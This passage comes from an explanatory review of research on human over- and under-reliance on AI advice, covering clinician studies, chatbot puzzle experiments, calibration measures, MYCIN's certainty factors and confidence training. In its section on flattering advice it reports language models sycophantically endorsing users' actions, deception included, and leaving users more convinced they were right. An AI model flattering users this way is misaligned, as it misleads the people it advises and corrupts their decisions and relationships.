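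Thirteen of the 22 studies reported a measure of over-reliance and only eight reported one of under-reliance, so the literature as a whole is better suited to detecting over-reliance. Twenty of the studies used members of the public or online workers, often on tasks outside their knowledge, and seven used simulated systems. In a second review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) also concluded that research on reliance largely neglects realistic decisions. People may accept advice more readily when nothing depends on the answer, and improving the formulas would not correct for that.

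### 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions

Campagner and colleagues applied their own measures to four experiments with a total of 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. The clinicians made diagnoses from knee scans, heart tracings, spinal X-rays or short videos from inside the gut, before and after seeing the system's advice. Most of the decisions came from the video study.

Two of the measures are odds ratios that compare mistakes with the corresponding successes. The first compares how often wrong advice led clinicians to abandon a right answer with how often they kept it. The second compares how often clinicians kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they switched. A value above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the success.

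| Task | Final answers matching the advice | Switches to the system's answer (share of all cases) | Misled by wrong advice (odds ratio) | Ignored right advice (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 71% | 3% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Heart tracings | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Gut videos | 81% | 7% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| All | 79% | 7% | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Overall, clinicians whose first answer was right usually kept it when the advice was wrong, but those whose first answer was wrong ignored right advice more often than they took it. Under-reliance was therefore more common than over-reliance, although the seven orthopaedists who read the X-rays showed little of either.

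On knee scans, the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the simulated system was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the system would have been right in only about 52% of disagreements, so switching to its answer more often would have gained the radiologists almost nothing unless they could also tell when to switch. The figure of 6.94 for knee scans is therefore less alarming than it looks, although Campagner and colleagues suggest a campaign to make radiologists more aware of what the technology can do. On heart tracings, the clinicians were right 56% of the time and the system 70%. On the same assumption, cases where only the system was right would outnumber cases where only the clinician was right by nearly two to one, so following the system more often would have improved the clinicians' accuracy.

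Campagner and colleagues also calculate an overall score for appropriate reliance, which was 51%. When the clinician and the system are both right from the start, the case counts as a success only if the clinician becomes more confident, so a case where the radiologist is already completely confident counts as a failure. The score therefore doesn't mean that clinicians mishandled half the advice. About 70% of all final answers were both correct and in agreement with the system, which suggests that clinicians used its advice well more than half the time.

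In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, from the same group, pooled largely the same experiments and reported that clinicians switched to the system's answer in 28% of the cases where it contradicted their first answer. This is compatible with the 7% in the table, because the system contradicted them in 27% of all cases, and 28% of 27% is between 7% and 8%. But the paper's figure for appropriate reliance was 28%, compared with 51% in the other paper. For heart tracings alone, the figures were 17% and 52%. Different ways of handling changes in confidence may explain these gaps. Until someone reconciles the figures, neither paper gives a safe estimate of how often clinicians use advice well.

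Campagner and colleagues criticise Guo's approach for rewarding people who accept right advice but not those who reject wrong advice. This seems to be a misreading, because in the photograph example, 30 of the 75 right answers at the benchmark come from rejecting the system's wrong advice.

### Advice without a single right answer

All these measures require advice that a user can clearly accept or reject, and a correct answer to compare it with. A chatbot's advice often meets neither condition. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a person choosing between two options who asks a language model for help. The model may give arguments for both and recommend neither. Or its argument for one option may persuade the person, who still chooses the other, and it is unclear whether this counts as relying on the model.

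Conversation makes it harder to identify a user's first answer. By the time the woman with the headache has answered several of a chatbot's questions, they will have shaped her idea of which symptoms matter. Researchers could ask for her opinion before she starts typing, but much of the chatbot's influence may come from small changes, over many messages, in how she sees the problem.

When a long reply is partly right and partly wrong, researchers could score each part separately, which would at least show whether the user followed the good advice and rejected the bad. Omissions are harder to score because she can't accept or reject a warning she never received. A count of accepted errors would miss the omission, even if she stayed at home because of it.

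For writing and planning, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's output people adopt, for example by counting words or suggestions. This works even when there is no single correct answer, but the amount people adopt is a poor guide to its importance. A traveller who copies a chatbot's entire packing list but ignores its one line about needing a visa has adopted nearly all of the output and missed the most important advice.

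Reliance is harder to measure when the advice concerns a personal choice. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should leave a secure job to live closer to his elderly parents. Researchers can check what it tells him about his pension or the cost of housing, and measure his reliance on those claims in the usual way. But they have no correct answer for how much his parents' company is worth to him.

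Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose judging reliance by its outcome, such as whether people achieved their goals or whether their well-being suffered. A user would rely too much if they relied on the model and didn't get the result they wanted, and too little if they failed without it when relying on it was the only way to succeed. This requires no answer key, but it brings back the problem of hindsight. If the man follows sensible advice to move and his new employer then goes bankrupt, he would count as having relied too much. To show that he relied too little by staying, researchers would need to know how his life would have turned out if he had moved.

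Outcomes are more useful for comparing groups. Suppose researchers randomly assigned people facing similar decisions to use a chatbot or not. If the chatbot users were worse off a year later, the advice probably did harm on average, although nobody could tell which individuals had relied on it too much. Researchers would have to choose the outcome carefully. Satisfaction with a decision is easy to ask about, but language models tend to agree with their users, so people may be pleased with a bad decision because a chatbot endorsed it.

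Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people open the sources a model cites, what follow-up questions they ask and how confident they are in their final answers. Each measure is ambiguous by itself. For example, a user may ignore the sources because they trust the model blindly or because they already know the subject. Confidence is more informative when researchers plant some errors in the advice. If people become just as confident after reading wrong answers as after right ones, they are not telling the two apart.

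## How often do people rely too much, and why?

The results of older research seem mixed. In some experiments, people abandoned algorithms that outperformed them. In others, they preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, and in a flight simulator they followed a computer even when their own instruments contradicted it. Newer experiments with chatbots mostly find too much reliance, but some use chatbots that are wrong far more often than people would expect in everyday use.

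### Aversion, appreciation and the flight simulator

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of a series of real past applicants and forecast how well the applicant had gone on to do. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Some participants first did 15 practice cases and learned after each one how close they and the model had come. Others saw only the model's results, only their own, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more applicants.

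In all five of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the model was more accurate than people, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had seen it outperform them. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. A driver whose own short cut adds 20 minutes to a trip will probably think little of it, but may stop trusting a navigation app that makes the same error. Pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation, because the result was similar when participants chose between the model and another participant.

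Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people revising an estimate moved further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. This preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting.

These results are compatible. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to use the model when they had not seen it perform. It also matters what the algorithm is compared with, since people who would trust an algorithm over a stranger may still prefer their own judgment. *Algorithm Appreciation*, Boston University's summary of the research, repeats a suggestion that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for somebody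 else, but this remains a conjecture.

Neither finding shows whether people give advice too much weight or too little, because both compare the weight people give to advice from a machine with the weight they give to advice from a person. Suppose someone gives an estimate a weight of 0.3 when it comes from a person and 0.4 when it comes from an algorithm. They appreciate algorithms in Logg's sense, but still rely too little on the algorithm if its advice deserves a weight of 0.8.

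In flight-simulator research, people followed a machine more than they should have. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions to people who flew without one. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and accurate gauges contradicted them.

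Much of the contrast with algorithm aversion probably comes from whether people notice a system's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the true result after every practice forecast, and a forecast of someone's exact ranking is nearly always at least slightly off. The simulator's computer was usually right, and someone who had stopped watching the gauges was unlikely to notice when it was wrong. A person using a chatbot at home is usually in a similar position to the simulator's users, because nobody tells them which answers are wrong.

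### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot set to be right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested reliance on a chatbot in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5.

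Some participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on others, with a short explanation either way. Participants didn't have to consult it or accept its answers.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

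Accounts of this result give different figures. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that people adopted wrong answers over 80% of the time. The paper gives 79.8% for the first experiment and 73.2% across all three. Both of the paper's figures leave out puzzles on which people never opened the chat. With those included, participants in the first experiment followed the chatbot on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong.

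The share of right answers gives a better idea of how much harm this did. The table includes people who had the chatbot but chose not to use it.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment on rewards: no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment on rewards: reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

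In the first experiment, people followed wrong advice in 42% of cases, but it lowered accuracy by only about 14 percentage points, a third of that figure. In most of the other two-thirds of those cases, people would probably have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are tempted to give. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out such cases for this reason.

Right advice raised accuracy by 25 points, so participants were better off on average with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. If people had used it the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would have helped them if it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave call accepting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", but acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Participants had no way of knowing that the experimenters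 had set this chatbot to give some wrong answers.

Their confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the experiment on rewards, which asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been set to give right or wrong answers.

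### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who used the chatbot at least twice also did worse under the limit, but whether the chatbot was right affected their accuracy far more. Under the limit, they solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 12.1% when it was set to be wrong.

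In that experiment, people under time pressure were no more likely to follow wrong answers than people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, time pressure made people more likely to accept a wrong answer rather than correct it, but the margin of error was very wide. The evidence is clearer that hurried people do worse on puzzles, with or without advice.

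Payment and feedback had more effect on how people used the chatbot. In an experiment with 450 people, half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6%. These participants became more selective after seeing errors, whereas Dietvorst's became less willing to use the model at all. One reason may be that Dietvorst's participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten forecasts at once, while Shaw and Nave's could decide puzzle by puzzle.

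Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It also gives no sign that either made wrong advice less harmful overall. As the table shows, people with rewards and feedback were 19 points less accurate with a wrong chatbot than without one, compared with 12 points for the other group. These gaps are imprecise because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. Rewards and feedback also made people better at the puzzles in general, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by more.

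### Film questions that the model gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit ignorance when a chatbot offers an answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got such questions wrong almost every time.

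In one experiment, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without the model to 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In an experiment that also asked about confidence, people rated theirs at an average of 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it.

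The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In another experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

Financial incentives made people only slightly more careful. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they had a better than even chance of being right. When the researchers repeated this rule beside every question and let people choose whether to ask for advice, those with access to the model declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. People without the model declined 41% and got 27% right. On those figures, people with the model lost 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent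 for people without it.

These figures show how susceptible people are to wrong advice, not how often it misleads them in daily life. Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions because the model fails on them. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 10% of the questions people ask in daily life, and they accept 80% of its wrong answers. It would mislead them on at most 8% of their questions, but an experiment that used only the questions it gets wrong would find them accepting bad advice 80% of the time.

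Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This is too strong, since participants didn't know that the advice was usually wrong, or even which model they were consulting. The researchers also tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to chatbots of that quality could reasonably expect an answer to be better than a guess. An average confidence of 76 is harder to defend, because the questions were about obscure details that few people would remember.

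Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when a model is usually right. If they do, most of the answers they give instead will be correct, and the harm will be limited to the few questions where they should have admitted ignorance.

### Seven advisers that people used too little

In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), Zonca, Giampino and colleagues found that people relied too little on artificial advisers. The 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought it was drifting and rated their confidence. They then saw an adviser's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction.

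Each participant worked with seven advisers for 54 rounds each, and the researchers based most of the advisers' characteristics on the participant's results. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and one was 20 points less accurate. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one was more confident and the other less. Another two differed in whether their confidence indicated when they were right. The last adviser matched the participant in every respect.

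Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisers, and the advice raised their average accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first of two experiments. Even the least accurate adviser did not make them less accurate on average. But they gave advice an average weight of only 0.36. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the right weight would have been about 0.5.

The loss was greatest with the best adviser. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 16 points, but copying it every time would have added another 6. Zonca and colleagues also calculated the best answer someone could have given in each round from the information available, and participants fell 12 points short of that. One of the mistakes was to see broken-leg exceptions where there were none. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes it as accepting that the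 adviser knows more on average but too often insisting that this case is different.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate their own estimates and each adviser's were. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.35, almost the same as before, and the information did not significantly improve how well they used the advice overall. Not knowing the adviser's quality therefore can't explain most of the error.

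Zonca's participants differed from the puzzle-solvers and film-watchers in several ways that could explain the opposite result. They committed to an answer before they saw the advice. They had seen the dots themselves, whereas many people asked about a turtle in an obscure animated film have no basis for an answer. They also learned the right answer after every round, and the adviser gave them a line on a screen rather than a sentence with reasons. No experiment has varied all of these factors together, so it is unclear which matters most.

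The woman with the headache is partly in both situations. She can feel her symptoms, but she may have no idea what they mean, and she doesn't usually write down an opinion before she asks. On the evidence so far, she is more likely to rely too much on the chatbot to tell her what her symptoms mean than to tell her how bad the pain is.

### Experts and novices

People who know a subject well are more likely to dismiss good advice, even though they should be better at spotting bad advice. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on an algorithm less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with more knowledge of the subject also relied less on a statistical forecast and did worse. When clinicians in Campagner's study got their first answer wrong,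 they ignored correct advice more often than they took it.

Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right on 20% of the scans and the most experienced on 46%.

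An expert who gives a system little weight may be right to do so. A forecaster who is as accurate as the algorithm, and makes different errors, should give its estimate a weight of about 0.5, while a novice whose typical error is three times as large should give it 0.9. Experts go wrong when they discount a system that is better than they are, and they can struggle to recognise one because they are used to others consulting them.

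General reasoning ability also seems to help. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. But those puzzles could be solved by reasoning alone, and a clever person without medical training can't work out that way whether two drugs are safe together.

### Confident and fluent wording

People give more weight to advisers who sound sure. Zonca and colleagues found that participants followed an adviser more when its average confidence was higher, even if it was no more accurate. Participants discounted the confidence ratings of advisers that were always confident, but much less than a rational user would. The error persisted when the researchers told them each adviser's average confidence and accuracy.

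Participants were influenced by how confident an adviser generally sounded, but paid too little attention to changes in its confidence from one round to the next. Those changes are useful if the adviser tends to be surer when it is right. This may matter with chatbots, since one that sounds equally sure of everything can influence users without helping them tell which answers are more likely to be right.

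These advisers expressed confidence as a position on a scale. The evidence that fluent prose has the same effect is less direct. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently and with reasons, but the study had no hesitant version for comparison. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation of their results, that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. They leave it to later research to find out whether the cause is fluency, trust in the AI or a feeling that it is easier to commit to an available answer. One participant in the Oxford trial gave the chatbot's apparent confidence as a reason for believing it. Experiments that change how a system labels its own confidence provide a better test.

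### The effort of checking

Checking advice takes work, and a finished answer makes that work seem unnecessary. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could ask for a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had secretly removed one important step. The researchers warned them that such systems can make mistakes and offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan for each event.

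People asked for the advice on 81% of the events, and more than half of the plans they then submitted were very close to the AI's text. Only 15% of these plans included the step missing from the advice, compared with 30% of the plans from people who had declined it. But the advised plans were more complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for the plans written without advice.

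People chose whether to ask, so those who asked may already have been worse at planning. In addition, a language model did the scoring. The result still fits the errors of omission in the flight simulator.

The experiments with payment suggest that people can often check advice but don't bother. Shaw and Nave gave two groups the same puzzles, and the group with rewards and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers. Marcoccia's participants asked for advice less often when money was at stake. When the researchers kept reminding them of the payments, they asked on an average of 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. The researchers also cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that people made fewer errors with automated aids when they had to answer for their accuracy.

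Not checking was often reasonable, because people lost nothing by making a mistake in most of these experiments. It would be more alarming if people checked as little when their savings were at risk, but we can't learn whether they would from experiments with stakes of 10 or 20 cents.

### Doubt about oneself

Colombatto's participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI before making each plan. Those with less confidence in themselves or more confidence in the AI asked for advice more often and copied more of it. In Zonca's experiments, the most overconfident participants gave advice the least weight and used it worst.

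Self-doubt is often justified. Someone who has never organised a recruitment event should probably use more of the AI's plan than someone who runs them every month. Self-doubt causes over-reliance only when people underestimate their ability relative to the system's, or when they conclude that they have nothing to add and stop looking for mistakes.

Advice also affects how confident people feel. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and those who received it became more confident both in the AI and in themselves. Some of this increase may be justified if the advice was good, but the puzzle-solvers and film-watchers became more confident even when the advice was wrong. Someone who doubted their own judgement at first can therefore end up sure of a wrong answer and less likely to look for a second opinion.

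### Generalising from a system's successes

Most people judge a chatbot by the answers they have already had from it. They can most easily recognise a good answer on subjects they know, which may not be the subjects they need advice on. A keen cook who gets sensible answers about sauces may come to trust the same chatbot on pensions, even if its answers about pensions are much worse.

In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung propose a way people could learn whom to trust without ever finding out the right answers. People would treat an adviser as accurate if it agrees with them when they feel sure. This is sensible as long as their confident opinions are usually right and the adviser reached its view independently. But under this rule, someone who is confidently wrong about a subject will rate a system that corrects them as less accurate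 and trust one that shares their mistake.

The evidence that past success leads to over-reliance on chatbots is mostly indirect. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI were considerably more likely to follow wrong answers. But they measured trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. In Colombatto's first experiment, people who used AI more often copied slightly more of its advice (a correlation of 0.16). A better test would be to give people a run of right answers on one subject and then measure how readily they accept wrong answers on another.

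Dietvorst's experiments show that people also generalise from a system's failures. Whether they generalise from its failures or its successes depends on which they see. A chatbot that says a restaurant is open when it is closed loses users' trust at once, but one that leaves a tax deadline out of its answer may keep their trust until the penalty notice arrives, and perhaps after that.

### Advice that flatters

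Language models tend to agree with the people who consult them, which researchers call sycophancy. Training can teach models to do this, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received flattering responses became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

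Quarrels between friends rarely have a known right answer, so these experiments can't show how many people the flattery misled. They do show that users' ratings are a poor way to detect the problem, because people gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. A company that adjusts its chatbot to please users could therefore make its advice worse without receiving any complaints.

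Sycophancy also makes agreement less informative. In the earlier example, a user who was right 70% of the time and a system that was right 85% of the time were right on 93% of the questions on which they agreed. If the system instead repeats the user's stated opinion on half of all questions, the two will agree more often, on 82% of questions instead of 64%, but they will be right on only 79% of those. A user who doesn't know the system does this will still feel 93% sure.

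The way someone phrases a question can therefore affect how much weight the answer deserves. If the woman with the headache types "it's probably just a migraine, isn't it?", a sycophantic chatbot is likely to agree, and she will mistake its agreement for independent evidence. Its reply is more likely to tell her something new if she describes her symptoms without mentioning her theory.

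## Can a system tell users how reliable its advice is?

Users could weigh advice more easily if each answer came with an estimate of how likely it was to be right. MYCIN attached numbers of roughly this kind to its conclusions, and language models will state a percentage on request. Such numbers help only if they match how often the system is right and users respond to them sensibly, and each of these conditions often fails.

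### MYCIN's certainty factors

The specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules seldom claimed that one fact proved another. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the program's developers, reports that the specialists used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The developers therefore gave nearly every rule a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, from −1 (disproves it) to 1 (proves it).

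When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, the program combines them like this:

Combined certainty = X + Y(1 − X)

Suppose one rule supports a particular bacterium with strength 0.6 and another supports it with strength 0.5. The combined figure is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. One way to read the sum is that the first rule removes 60% of the doubt and the second removes half of the remaining 40%, which leaves 20%.

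The probability that the patient has this bacterium depends on how much doubt there was at the start, as well as on the certainty factor of 0.8. If the bacterium had a 50% chance before the program considered the evidence, the doubt shrinks from 50% to 10%, so the probability is now 90%. If it had a 10% chance, the doubt shrinks from 90% to 18%, and the probability is 82%. The certainty factor is close to the probability only when the conclusion was very unlikely to begin with. MYCIN's makers thought it reasonable to assume this for the identity of an organism, because there are many candidates. But they used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where one of the answers must start with a chance of at least 50%.

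Certainty factors can even rank a less likely conclusion above a more likely one, as Adams showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90%, and of another from 20% to 80%. The evidence removes half of the doubt about the first disease and three-quarters of the doubt about the second, so the second has a certainty factor of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the first, even though it is less likely.

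The formula also assumes that the rules draw on separate evidence. Eight rules, each with a strength of only 0.3, combine to 0.94, which is far too high if all eight are based on the same fever. The original version also subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. If eight or nine rules had built up a certainty of 0.999, a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 cut it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 at which MYCIN stopped considering a conclusion. Bill van Melle, a member of the group, later changed the formula so that the same evidence gives a certainty above 0.99.

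Some of the numbers were meant to reflect more than likelihood. The rule for burned patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because this bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 could mean either that the evidence made a conclusion somewhat more likely or that the expert who wrote the rule was unsure of it.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later proved that the original definition of the factors contradicts the formulas for combining them. A consistent version must use the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the evidence is when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Shortliffe, who had helped to invent the factors, went further with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. They recommended replacing the factors with belief networks, which represent the links between facts as probabilities.

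MYCIN still chose drugs about as well as specialists did. Adams thought the flaws did little harm because the program's chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. It also chose drugs to cover several likely organisms, so it didn't need to identify the single most likely one. The certainty factors were good enough for its own calculations, but a physician who read 0.8 as an 80% chance would have misunderstood them.

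### Calibration and its limits

A stated confidence is easier to interpret if it is calibrated. This means that of all the answers a system gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is its expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

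Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 0.10.

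This system is right on 130 of the 200 questions, or 65%. If it stated 65% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help a user decide which answers to follow. Researchers therefore usually report a measure of discrimination as well. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 50% for the system that always states 65%, and about 55% for the original one.

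Whether the original system's labels help depends on how accurate the user is without advice. Suppose a user would be right on 65% of each group alone. If they follow the answers marked 90% and keep their own answers elsewhere, they will be right on 70% of the first group and 65% of the second, or 67.5% overall. The constant 65% would have gained them nothing. A user who would be right 80% of the time alone should ignore this system. If they believe the 90% and follow those answers, their accuracy in that group falls to 70%, and their overall accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

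A system with a low overall calibration error can also be badly calibrated on particular subjects. For example, a chatbot might state 80% confidence in every answer but be right on 95% of questions about minor ailments and 65% of questions about drug doses. If people ask equally many of each, its overall calibration error is zero, but users who believe the stated confidence would still give its answers about doses too much weight.

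*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration misses a lot, especially when a model must repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help. A chatbot can be calibrated about the answers it gives and still answer too early, for example by judging a headache without asking how suddenly the pain began.

### The percentages that language models state

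Many current models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and researchers can ask them to finish with a percentage for how likely the answer is to be right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with three small, publicly downloadable models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to a set of maths problems. The percentages clustered at a few high values whether the answers were right or wrong.

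Developers improve the reasoning of such models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, stating low confidence in a doubtful answer earns no extra reward.

Developers can change this by subtracting a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The penalty for stating 90% is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, an average of 0.25. Stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible. The Brier score is the average of these penalties over many answers.

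Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. The training covered only maths. The table shows averages over eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of general questions, with calibration errors in percentage points.

| Training | Right answers (maths) | Calibration error (maths) | Right answers (general) | Calibration error (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 34.4 | 45.4% | 46.9 |
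| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 31.5 | 43.9% | 51.5 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 65.3% | 14.5 | 44.0% | 31.2 |
| The same, after practice with varied confidence | 67.2% | 8.6 | 45.7% | 18.2 |

Before further training, the model was right on 59% of the maths problems, with a calibration error of 34 points. If nearly all of this error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 94%. Training that rewarded only right answers made the model better at maths but hardly improved its calibration, and its calibration error on general questions grew. Rewarding both right answers and calibration more than halved the calibration error in maths without reducing accuracy.

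The penalty is less effective than it could be because training can only reward or punish percentages that the model produces. If a model nearly always states 95%, it seldom states 30%, so training has few chances to reinforce 30% when that answer would have received a smaller penalty. Even after training with the penalty, the model was 39% less accurate on a hard maths test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was less than 10% lower.

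Wang and colleagues therefore gave the model examples of varied confidence before the reinforcement learning began. Each example's confidence was the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the result of that attempt, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. For a problem that the model solved 40% of the time, a right attempt carried a confidence of 70% and a wrong one 20%. The last row of the table shows the result. On general questions, however, a right answer had only a 71% chance of carrying a higher confidence than a wrong one, up from 66% before any of this training but below the 86% reached in maths after it. Someone who asks a model about a subject outside its calibration training may get lower percentages that aren't much better at separating good answers from bad.

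A single percentage also has to cover both whether the model can usually solve this kind of problem and whether this particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence once before working on a problem and again after answering it. It compared the first figure with the model's success rate over many attempts at the problem, and the second with the result of that particular attempt. On maths problems, this cut a small model's calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best single-figure method. A user could use the first figure to decide whether to look for a better adviser, and the second to decide whether to follow the answer.

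Finlay and colleagues kept a reward for right answers because a model rewarded only for calibration can score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Calibration alone is therefore a poor target for developers.

The models in both studies are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and the tests had answers that a program could check. The results show that training can make stated confidence much more reliable, but not how far a user should believe a leading chatbot that claims to be 90% sure about a pension.

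### "Probably", "I think" and other hedges

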